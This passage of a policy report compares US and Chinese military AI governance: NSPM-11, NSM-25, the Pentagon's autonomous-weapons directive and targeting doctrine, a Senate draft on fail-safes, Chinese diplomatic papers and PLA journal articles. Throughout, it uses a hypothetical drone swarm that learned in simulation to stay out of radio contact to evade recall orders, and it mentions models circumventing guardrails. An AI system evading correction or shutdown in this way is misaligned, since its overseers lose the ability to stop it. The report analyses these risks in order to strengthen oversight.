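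But the clause can delay the response to a dangerous flaw. The maker of a commercial model may well be the first to learn that it misbehaves, because the company has many other customers and studies the model continuously. It can withdraw or change a civilian product the same day, but for a military system it now needs government approval first, and the flawed model keeps running until that comes. The rule is defensible, because officials may approve changes quickly and an unapproved update could itself make a weapon unpredictable. Still, the government needs its own people who can recognise dangerous behaviour and stop it, because the only others who could, the company's staff, now need permission to act.

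The White House seems to recognise that this capacity is incomplete. It orders agencies to prioritise research into technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also calls for an AI test range and gives defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk. These orders are sensible, but they are in tension with the instruction to deploy frontier models without delay, because agencies must assure that the models have these qualities while their researchers are still working out how to achieve them.

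The memorandum's penalties fall on suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers lasting at most a year. Because those policies include the assurance standard, a company whose AI repeatedly proved uncontrollable could lose its contracts, though most commentary treats the rule as a weapon against firms like Anthropic. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) identifies a weakness on the government's side, which is that the memorandum creates no dedicated body or reporting duty to enforce its promises on accountability and leaves them to commanders and agency heads.

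### What the Biden memorandum did differently

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, the national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* calls NSM-25, at nearly 40 pages, by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind up to then. NSM-25's full title includes the words "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness", but the word "safety" does not appear anywhere in NSPM-11.

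*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) ordered the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of frontier models before their release. Among other things, the testers were to examine whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, and whether it could automate the development of other models able to do so. This is much closer to what AI researchers mean by loss of control than anything in NSPM-11, but it applied to commercial models that companies were about to release and set no standard for weapons.

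The Biden administration tested AI through a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and pressed for shared international norms. Under Trump, the security agencies test AI themselves and write assurance requirements into contracts. Contracts give the government leverage over companies that could decline a voluntary test, but the agencies that judge whether a system is controllable are also under orders to field it quickly. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 also discards the layers of review that NSM-25 required before deployment.

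Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in his half of the article by Nguyen and Horowitz once the rhetoric is set aside, especially in the principle that human commanders remain accountable. His main doubt is whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. He may be right about accountability, but accountability determines who answers for a weapon after it has gone wrong, and a commander can be fully accountable for a system that nobody can stop. The two memoranda differ a good deal on that second problem. NSM-25 identified dangerous autonomous behaviour and asked for voluntary tests, while NSPM-11 requires steerability without explaining why a system might lack it.

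### A targeting doctrine that outsiders cannot read

Bloomberg reported on 25 June that in April the Pentagon had approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the process by which the services choose what to attack and match each target with a weapon. The Pentagon has not published the revision, so the 2018 edition is the latest the public can read. Outsiders know the new text through Bloomberg's account of internal documents, which other outlets repeated.

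The most important phrase describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates each action. The size of the change depends on what counts as an action, which might be a drone turning its camera toward a suspicious truck, a program adding the truck to a list of targets, or a missile launch. In *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, Amoussou (2026) describes AI starting certain targeting steps under a human supervisor. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) interprets the phrase as ending the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

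Amoussou's more modest reading fits the reported wording better, but it is not necessarily more reassuring. Directive 3000.09 does not apply when AI, running on a computer at headquarters, starts the steps that come before an attack. If AI could start the attack itself, the system would be an autonomous weapon, and the directive would normally require senior officials to review it, a requirement that doctrine cannot waive.

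A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that commanders keep control of every engagement. Hegseth told senators, according to CNN, that "AI is not making lethal decisions." CNN also notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. The officials' statements are consistent with the new doctrine because they describe the tools in use today, while the doctrine describes systems that may come later. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that the speed of future war, and adversaries' success with AI, might require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American plans look reckless, so this detail needs confirmation from the doctrine's text.

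The move from initiating to monitoring changes what happens when a person does nothing. Under the old arrangement, if the naval officer who receives a proposed attack every ninety seconds is distracted, unsure or asleep, the countdown runs out and no one fires. If a monitored system can start the attack itself, the attack goes ahead unless she stops it in time. Even if AI starts only the earlier steps, she may be shown a target that already has a weapon assigned and an aircraft on its way, and refusing at that point takes more confidence than declining to begin.

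*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI informs. If people who must approve each step can end up doing so without scrutiny, people who only watch will stop scrutinising even more easily.

The doctrine may recognise this. Wondrasek quotes it as warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and conceding that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. If the quotations are accurate, the warning would be one of the most direct acknowledgements of eroding human control in American doctrine. But they are hard to rely on, because the more detailed news summaries of Bloomberg's report do not include them. Wondrasek also says that the doctrine provides no ethical guidelines alongside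 the concession. The warning itself would not oblige anyone to give the officer more time.

The U.S. Air Force has already updated its own targeting publication to incorporate changes from the joint one, including 50 revised definitions, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). Airmen will therefore learn rules whose source the public cannot check. American joint targeting doctrine is now about as hard to study as the PLA's unpublished 2020 guidelines.

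### The directive that was due in September

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. Congress might know which, because the department must report any change to lawmakers.

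The order requires the update to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software presumably cannot be a link in it. Read literally, the phrase would be a good basis for a rule about misalignment, because a swarm that avoids recall orders does not respect the chain of command, whatever the cause. But the phrase would apply equally to a commercial model that declines a lawful order because of its maker's usage policy, which was the main concern in June 2026.

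The update is also the best chance to close the gap around target-recommending software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that directs one. The paper argues that the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike makes the lethal decision and the drone only carries it out, so a rule that covers only the drone leaves out the software that makes the decision.

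That definition would cover battle-management software that commands other weapons by itself. It would be less likely to cover programs such as those at Project Convergence, because a person's approval of each proposed target counts as further human intervention. CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include those programs but goes beyond its own definition. Whoever drafts the update would have to choose between the two. The broader version better addresses the erosion of control, which happens where a person still formally gives approval. But it would also send much ordinary intelligence software to senior review, which a Pentagon under orders to remove barriers is unlikely to want.

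Small Wars Journal expected that the update might loosen the rules for less dangerous systems while retaining a human in the loop for lethal ones. The existing directive does not require a human in the loop. A new version that did require one for lethal force would be the strictest American policy on autonomous weapons so far.

NSPM-11 also requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The previous revision took a decade, so annual reviews could help policy keep up with AI. They could also make it easier to relax a safeguard each time it hinders a programme.

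### Congress asks for a way to intervene

Congress has used more explicit language than the White House. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon. Its mandate covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and how people can remain able to override it. Neither the weapons directive nor NSPM-11 addresses what happens to control when a machine is as capable as the officers supervising it. However, the committee can only study the problem and recommend policy, so the provision does not require any programme to build an override.

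The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require operators to be able to supervise a system and to intervene in or stop what it is doing. Systems would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law, so that a later secretary of defense could not simply delete it, and would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

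Several of these provisions fill gaps in the 2023 directive. For example, a duty to enable manual control is stronger than a duty to provide clear procedures for switching off. But the draft, as the association describes it, does not require the fail-safe to work independently of the AI. The contractor could choose either a software command to return to manual control or a timer on a separate circuit. A swarm that had learned to stay out of radio contact would never receive the command, but the timer would still work.

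The requirement to record a system's targeting logic raises a different problem. Engineers can log a neural network's inputs and outputs, but it is hard to determine why an input led to a particular output, and the system's own explanation may be wrong. The input data would still help an investigator learn why, for example, a drone attacked a fishing boat.

The most useful provision for detecting misalignment may be the incident repository, a database of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a swarm failed to return when recalled, its crew might blame a bad radio link, but forty such failures in the database, all on patrols close to an island, would suggest that the swarm had learned the behaviour. Civil aviation collects reports of near misses for the same reason. The repository would depend on crews reporting events that caused no damage, and on someone having time to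 look for patterns.

The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. That suggests intervention and fail-safes have support from both parties in the Senate, even while the White House is trying to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The Pentagon would have to change how it builds these weapons only if the full Senate and the House agree on a single text and the president signs it.

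The Pentagon is creating an organisation to use these weapons on a large scale. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo describes the mission as building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive drones. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention keeping those forces under control.

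### More words for control, fewer checks on it

Klare argues that the administration has become more cautious, partly because of evidence that advanced models had circumvented the guardrails their programmers imposed. He cites NSPM-11's requirement for rigorous testing as a departure from Trump's earlier directives. That is fair compared with 2025, when the White House was mostly concerned with removing regulation, but NSPM-11 looks more like a partial return to NSM-25. If misbehaving models did influence NSPM-11, the published text doesn't include that reason, which might have helped engineers know what to look for.

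The vocabulary has nonetheless improved. A presidential order, NSPM-11, now requires agencies to adopt only AI whose internal behaviour they can shape. For misalignment, NSPM-11 meets only one part of the three-part test for acknowledging a risk. It requires something that would help, but it neither names the danger nor explains how it arises. The Chinese journal articles that CSET studied name the danger and explain it, but they don't require a remedy. Omitting the reason weakens NSPM-11's requirement, because an engineer who has never heard that a system can learn to avoid correction will probably demonstrate steerability in the easiest way, by giving the model a new instruction and showing that it complies.

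The evidence that safeguards have weakened is stronger for some dangers than for others. The 2023 directive's duties on unintended engagements still stand, as far as the public can tell. The trend is worse for the erosion of human control. NSM-25's layers of review are gone, the new targeting doctrine anticipates that people will monitor what they used to initiate, and no published rule guarantees them enough time to judge what they see. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. That charge is about civil liberties, but a similar suspicion about control is reasonable because the White House has set deadlines for nearly everything except proof that a fielded system can be stopped.

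The 2027 budget request would fund far more autonomous weapons while cutting the office that tests them. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and integrates drones for the Pentagon, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts its 2027 request at roughly $54 billion. The Arms Control Association reports that the same year's request would cut funding for the office of the director of operational test and evaluation by two-thirds. Under the Senate draft, that office would have to establish that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Congress can change both figures.

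## What China's official texts say about controlling military AI

China has asked other governments to ban weapons that kill indiscriminately, cannot be stopped, and independently learn abilities their makers did not expect. This description is closer to what AI researchers fear than anything in American policy on autonomous weapons. But almost no real weapon fits it, and the PLA has no known equivalent of the Pentagon's directive. China's diplomats wrote most of its official documents on controlling military AI, while the PLA's own published texts are mainly about acquiring it.

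### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA describes its modernization as three overlapping processes. Mechanization gives an army engines, armour and aircraft, and informatization links them through sensors, networks and precision weapons. Intelligentization adds AI to weapons, logistics, intelligence and command and leads to what the PLA calls intelligentized warfare. The PLA had not finished the first two when it began the third, so its leaders want all three to advance together.

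In October 2017, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". According to a Hoover Institution paper, Chinese strategists mean more by this term than putting AI into weapons. One scholar at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology applies it to the whole system of people, equipment and ways of fighting.

Much of AI's appeal to the PLA is faster command. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google program, beat one of the world's best Go players, and the PLA's Joint Staff Department took this as proof of what AI could do for commanders. PLA strategists expect AI to make up for human shortcomings and describe "intelligence dominance" as the core mechanism for victory. This goal is hard to reconcile with close human control, because a commander who wins by deciding faster than the enemy has less time to question what the software proposes.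 The Hoover paper also mentions a reported project to give officers on nuclear submarines an AI system that would reduce their mental burden. This could help tired officers, but interpreting sonar signals is part of that burden, so they would do less of it themselves.

### A dictionary and a textbook

The PLA's official dictionary has included an entry for "AI weapon" since 2011. Elsa Kania's *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) translates the definition as a weapon that uses AI "to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". According to the entry, such weapons often contain systems for managing information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out missions. The compilers were probably thinking of software that follows rules written by experts.

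The American directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that operates without further human intervention, which at least raises the question of what the operator should do. The Chinese dictionary entry does not mention an operator, so a weapon could fit its definition whether an officer approved every shot or none. The entry gives engineers no guidance on control, but a dictionary only explains terms, so the omission does not mean that the PLA approves of uncontrolled weapons.

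China's National Defense University uses the textbook *Science of Military Strategy* to teach senior officers how to plan and conduct wars. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University compares the 2020 revision with the previous one in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief. He classes the book as teaching material rather than doctrine, although its writers probably had access to China's unpublished military strategy. They wrote in a postscript that they had revised it partly because warfare was shifting from informatization to intelligentization.

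The revisers treated intelligentization mainly as something the PLA needs more of. Most of their chapters on the individual services now make it a requirement for building up forces. The navy chapter, for example, calls for research into intelligentized equipment, whereas the 2017 text concentrated on mechanized and informatized systems. None of the changes Wuthnow reports concerns keeping AI under control.

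The textbook does discuss control in other senses. One chapter covers "war control", meaning control over the course of a war, and a new section on political work covers the party's hold on its own troops. The textbook warns that enemy psychological warfare and attempts to incite defections are becoming more intense in informatized and intelligentized wars. As in the 2012 American text on "unauthorized parties", the concern is with people who might turn a force against its leaders. Wuthnow mentions no passage that considers whether a machine could stop obeying.

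### The five features of an unacceptable weapon

In December 2016 China told the other parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that it supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), similar to the existing protocol on blinding laser weapons. In April 2018 it submitted a paper that defined LAWS by five features but did not repeat that support (Kania 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Yet days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems".

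China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the five features almost word for word, but now uses them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It again suggests a ban modeled on the laser protocol, which bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their development.

The table applies each feature to the patrol swarm that learned in simulation to avoid recalls.

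| Feature | China's definition | Does the swarm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive payload, and the means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, because officers can still send it orders |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it has started | No, because a recall works whenever it gets through |
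| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it identifies vessels correctly |
| Evolution | Learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and abilities beyond human expectations | Doubtful, because it learned before it entered service |

China's term "evolution" comes closest to misalignment. Its definition covers a weapon that does its job but also acquires an ability nobody foresaw, because it is based on what people expected of the machine. The Pentagon's definition of a failure does not clearly cover such a weapon. China's definition also identifies the machine's own learning as a cause, while the Pentagon's list of causes does not include it.

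But evolution, which concerns what a weapon can do, is different from misalignment, which concerns the goal it pursues. A drone that finds a better way to follow a convoy has gained an ability and still serves the right goal. The swarm behind the island gained no remarkable ability, since it only had to fly to where the radio did not work.

The two ideas also differ in when the problem arises. Kania takes evolution to mean online learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, and she notes that an enemy could manipulate that learning. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the software before deployment, but that would not prevent misalignment, which can arise earlier, during training. The swarm would still have avoided recalls even if the navy had forbidden all learning at sea.

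Together, evolution and impossibility of termination resemble the loss of control that worries AI researchers, but China does not connect them. It treats the lack of an off switch as a property a weapon has from the start. Researchers also worry that a machine with a working off switch could learn to avoid it, so that evolution would make termination impossible. An engineer following China's definition would check that the switch exists, but would have no reason to test whether the weapon had learned to get around it.

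### Why almost no weapon qualifies

China proposes to ban only weapons that have all five features. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, described the features in 2022 as a package. A weapon that lacks any one of them is therefore exempt. Kania pointed out in 2018 that a weapon would be exempt if it had a fail-safe that shut it down when it malfunctioned.

This definition would ban very little. Kania observes that no military seems to want a weapon that its own side cannot stop, and a weapon that killed regardless of its target would already violate the law of armed conflict. The definition also requires that the weapon evolve, so the ban would not cover a machine that killed everyone in its path and could never be switched off but did not learn.

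China had to combine some features, because a ban based on lethality alone would cover every rifle. But it could have proposed banning any lethal autonomous weapon that people cannot stop, whether or not it learns. Other states also questioned the features. Canada, for example, asked whether emphasizing lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons.

China's standard for "acceptable" autonomous weapons is much more demanding. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law. The swarm fails this standard because nobody can suspend it while it is behind the island, but it is also far from having all five features that define an unacceptable weapon. China wants states to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, but does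 not say what should happen to weapons that are neither.

Many weapons could fall into this gap, including some China is developing. Kania quotes a senior missile designer at a Chinese state company who predicted that commanders would control future cruise missiles in real time, give them new tasks in flight, or use them in "fire-and-forget mode". A missile in that last mode hardly seems like one that people can suspend at any time.

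The 2022 paper also largely leaves out the software that erodes human control. In it, China argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concerns, and gives intelligence and reconnaissance drones as an example. But the paper lists observation as the first link in that chain. A reconnaissance drone's software could mistake a fishing boat for a missile boat and send its position to an officer who has ninety seconds to decide whether to attack. If the officer attacks, the software has contributed a great deal to that decision.

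### Human control and escalation since 2021

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, released by the foreign ministry in December 2021, contains China's firmest language on stopping AI weapons. China says that weapons must be under human control and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". It also asks states to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences, whereas the White House ordered American agencies in 2026 to field frontier models without delay. China's requests apply whether or not a weapon has the five features, so they would cover the swarm. But they are addressed to "countries" in general, and a diplomatic position paper does not bind PLA engineers.

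In 2025 China repeated the principle that humans must control weapons, but not its earlier request that they be able to suspend them. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), an April submission to the United Nations, the foreign ministry says that weapons must be under human control and proposes a risk-based testing system. The submission lets each state write its own rules to suit national conditions. A November CCW working paper from China (2025) mentions neither human control nor the five features. Both documents refer to the 2021 paper, so China does not seem to have abandoned the earlier request.

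The State Council, China's cabinet, issued an arms control white paper the same month. It says that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This is broader than the American phrase about unauthorised parties, because it could cover a hacker, a disobedient officer or a weapon that attacks without orders. The white paper does not specify which of these is meant. It also says that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war, a principle Mao Zedong taught long before AI became a concern. The party therefore has an ideological reason to insist on human control, whatever it thinks of the technical risk.

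Wu Qian, a spokesman for the Ministry of National Defense, also said that China wanted to ensure weapons always remained under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*. His statement is only slightly better evidence of the military's position than a foreign ministry paper, because the defence ministry mostly handles the PLA's public and foreign relations, while the Central Military Commission gives the orders.

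China's language on escalation has become less direct. In 2021 it warned that military AI could contribute to miscalculation and the "escalation of conflicts", and in 2022 it said AI should help prevent the "escalation of unintended conflicts". In April 2025 it referred only to misunderstandings and miscalculations. The white paper's section on military AI mentions strategic stability and arms races but not escalation. The word does appear in the section on cyberspace, where the white paper attributes the risk partly to military alliances and the deployment of cyber forces in the Asia-Pacific.

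That passage is typical of how China explains escalation. The 2021 warning likewise comes directly after a call for major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. In both cases China attributes escalation to the ambition of states, presumably the United States above all. Ambition does not explain an accidental clash between machines, like the one with the frigate, though it may well be the more common cause of war. China's papers therefore mention escalation without identifying the mechanism specific to AI, and they do not require anyone to guard against it.

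### A civilian framework that names loss of control

Chinese civilian authorities have written about loss of control much more openly than the military has. In September 2025 they released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes preventing loss of control among its principles. The framework describes a possible future in which AI acquires resources for itself, copies itself and competes with people for control. It also uses "loss of control" in a narrower sense, to mean knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons reaching people who might misuse it.

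The framework does not appear to apply to the military. It offers guidance to civilian developers and users, and the cybersecurity bodies behind it have no authority over the PLA, which answers to the Central Military Commission. China's data security law likewise leaves the rules on military data to the commission. The white paper came out two months after the framework, but its section on military AI cites the 2021 position paper and a 2023 diplomatic initiative rather than the framework.

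The framework could still influence the PLA indirectly. China encourages its armed forces to draw on civilian technology, so a company might test a model against the framework and later sell it to the military. But the framework is voluntary, and a PLA laboratory could retrain the model after buying it. The framework is mainly useful as evidence that officials in Beijing know what loss of control means and are willing to publish warnings about it, at least for civilian AI. Ignorance of the risk therefore does not explain why the military papers are vague.

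### Sincere concern or a free hand for the PLA

China's position may reflect real concern about weapons that escape human control. It may also be an attempt to constrain rivals and look responsible without restricting PLA programmes.

Kania's best evidence that the concern is real is the PLA's culture of command. The PLA is the armed wing of a party that prizes centralised control, and it hesitates to give its own officers much freedom, let alone machines. She therefore thinks it is unlikely to deploy fully autonomous weapons, though she finds it less uneasy about having people only supervise them. She also mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party, which suggests that the party has good reason to fear a weapon that disobeys.

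The content of the definition also suggests some real concern about loss of control. Requiring that a weapon be impossible to terminate already excludes nearly every weapon, so China could have stopped there if it merely wanted an empty ban. The definition also describes machines that learn beyond human expectations, which suggests that somebody involved had thought about the problem. China's 2018 paper recommends human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing caused by "breakaway from human control". According to the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China also continued to endorse a binding treaty when it proposed the definition in 2018, but this is weaker evidence because a treaty built on so narrow a definition would restrict China little.

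The evidence that China wanted to remain free to develop autonomous weapons comes mostly from what it did while calling for a ban. On the day its delegation called for the ban in 2018, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements did not formally conflict, because the delegation had stressed that the ban would cover only use, but a state that develops such swarms could have them ready if the ban failed or a war began. In October 2019 China told the United Nations that a treaty was needed to prevent "automated killing by machines". A month later the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as capable of full autonomy. Esper had an interest in making China look bad, and the manufacturers may have exaggerated, but the Chinese government controls arms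 exports and could have stopped the sales.

Kania connects this behaviour to "legal warfare", the PLA's practice of using international law to constrain and discredit opponents while avoiding constraints on itself. Support for a ban puts pressure on the United States, where public opinion matters more to the armed forces than it does in China. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) similarly reads the white paper as a sign that Beijing wants to shape emerging security norms and present itself as a leader in arms control. A government can want to influence the rules and still be sincere, since any state that feared a weapon would want rules about it. The 2022 paper itself gives stronger reason to doubt China's sincerity, because China argues there that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence and that states should choose their own measures for every acceptable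 weapon.

Both explanations are probably partly true. China has little reason to want weapons it cannot stop, so it can sincerely support banning them without restricting its own programmes. Concern alone is a weaker explanation for why the ban would cover only weapons with all five features, because a government worried about unstoppable weapons would not exempt those that do not learn.

A published PLA rule would be more convincing, especially one that barred deploying a weapon until its designers had proved they could stop it. As of 2020, Kania knew of no such rule, and the PLA had published no policy on how it tests autonomous weapons. The PLA may have secret rules, as it does for joint operations. Secret rules could make Chinese weapons safer, but they would do little to reassure a foreign navy that meets a Chinese swarm in the strait.

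## What Chinese defence journals say about AI escaping control

Officers, engineers and academics linked to the PLA have published thousands of articles and commentaries on AI in war, and they discuss the dangers of AI more freely than China's diplomats do. Many expect AI to misjudge targets, and many fear that it could turn a small clash into a war that neither side can stop. They write much less about AI that works well but pursues the wrong goal.

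Most of this writing exists only in Chinese, so foreign readers depend on a handful of surveys. The surveys differ on how worried the Chinese writers are, largely because the researchers chose articles in different ways.

### Five surveys and how they chose their articles

Ryan Fedasiuk wrote the oldest of the five, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), for CSET. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), also from CSET, covers the next few years. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al. 2026), from RAND, extends the coverage to mid-2025. Two researchers outside these American think tanks provide a check on their work. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read a year of the *PLA Daily* for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Jinghan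 Zeng went back as far as 1988 for *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025).

| Survey | Sample | Basis of selection | Finding on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (2020) | 58 journal articles, 2016–2020 | Articles on AI and future weapons | Authors often fear miscalculation and escalation |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 2020–2022, with detailed notes on 59 | Titles or abstracts that pair AI with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability | Many of the 59 distrust current AI and fear escalation |
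| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and news articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 mostly technical journals, plus keyword searches of the news | Little on uncontrolled AI or escalation |
| Takagi | About 370 *PLA Daily* articles, 2023 | Every article on military theory | Many articles discuss dangers, including weapons that defy their operators |
| Zeng | 140 journal articles, 1988–2022 | Titles containing both "intelligent" and "military" | Caution is rare and most authors want faster adoption |

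Bresnick's search terms were likely to turn up worried authors, because people who write about strategic stability tend to think it is in danger. Even so, only 59 of the 130 articles Bresnick read discuss obstacles to military AI. The report concentrates on those 59, so the alarm in it comes from a minority of the articles.

The RAND sample leans the other way because it includes technical journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and engineers writing about missile guidance have little reason to discuss whether a missile could start a war. For some articles, Wang and colleagues could get only the abstract, where authors are least likely to mention doubts. They also searched the *PLA Daily* and state television, so the silence they found is some evidence of indifference, but weaker than it first appears.

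Takagi avoided this problem by reading every theory article the newspaper published in 2023, whatever its subject. The sample covers only one year of one newspaper, but Takagi did not choose the articles based on whether they expressed worry.

### Models that nobody can explain

Bresnick lists twenty specific reasons the Chinese authors give for distrusting AI. Eight concern explainability, or whether people can tell why a system produced a particular result. In *National Defense Technology*, Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang attribute poor explainability to the neural networks and deep learning in autonomous weapons, which they say also make the weapons harder to predict. They name a more specific cause than the Pentagon's directive does.

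Many of the concerns in these journals are about unintended engagement. Zeng Zilin warns about adversarial samples, inputs an enemy designs to make a model err. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting argue that AI cannot make value judgments or tell combatants from civilians. Either weakness could, for example, cause a drone to sink a fishing boat.

Only two of the twenty reasons concern controllability. One is the sample's plainest statement about loss of control: people may be unable to control AI completely, which could endanger society. Bresnick attributes it to Du Jin, who wrote about crimes involving AI weapons, and Zhang Guyue, who wrote about the laws of war. Their articles appeared in *Academic Exploration* and the *Journal of Karamay*, which are not military journals.

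Takagi did, however, find *PLA Daily* articles on the risk of unmanned weapons "losing control and acting contrary to the human operator's intentions". That description would fit the patrol swarm that avoids recall orders, but the explanation Takagi reports would not, because one such article calls for preventing flaws in design and manufacture. The swarm had no such flaw in the usual sense, so an inspector looking for defects would pass it.

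Some *PLA Daily* writers compare networked drones to a flock of birds or a colony of bees, and hope that simple machines acting together will show an intelligence that none of them has alone. The Pentagon, by contrast, treats such emergent behaviour, which nobody designed, as a possible hazard. It can be useful, but only if it serves the commander, and it can also include a machine hiding behind an island to miss a recall.

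### An army short of data from war

Li Bo-xia and colleagues worry that the PLA lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons, because China has not fought a war in over four decades. Exercises provide some data, but they are smaller and less intense than real fighting, so a weapon trained on that data may behave differently in battle. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because an enemy tries to disguise what it is doing.

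A more mundane difficulty is a shortage of usable data. Qian Guixin and Sheng Da of the Dalian Naval Academy, writing about AI in naval gunnery, report that some military data exists on paper and that staff seldom digitise it. This introduces errors and keeps other units from using the data. Wang and colleagues found similar complaints in articles from 2024 and 2025, particularly about underwater sensing and complex air combat, so the shortage seems to have lasted.

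Several authors propose making up for the shortage of training data with simulated data, or with algorithms that learn from fewer examples. Both could make a weapon better at recognising ships. But the swarm learned to avoid recalls while training in a simulator, and more hours there would only have strengthened that behaviour. The surveys mostly discuss whether training data is accurate and plentiful, and seldom whether the goal it teaches is the right one.

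Several authors say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, so a full evaluation is impossible. They also complain that China lacks common standards for testing AI weapons, and that trials are expensive and can be dangerous. Some want every supplier to test its own component rigorously before anyone links the components together. For example, engineers would test a drone alone and then again as part of its swarm.

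This would be an improvement, because a swarm can fail in ways a single drone cannot. But it would still not reproduce the incident with the foreign frigate, because no Chinese testing ground can include the other navy's software.

### Commanders who cannot keep up

Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District describes intelligent systems that enable "instant kills". Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air defence brigade, imagine a system that works like a dispatch service. It would publish a live list of targets, assign each one to the most suitable weapon, and complete the attack autonomously. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones. No one can judge each decision made by 200 drones, so that operator is even less able to judge attacks than the officer who has ninety seconds for each proposed one.

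The same literature describes how human control erodes. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment. Other authors fear "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only the possibilities that the software has selected. Wang and colleagues report a concern that AI makes mistakes no human would make, and that users overlook them because they are hard to imagine. For example, an officer checking for errors caused by fatigue or carelessness would not think to check whether the software had mistaken a winch for a missile launcher.

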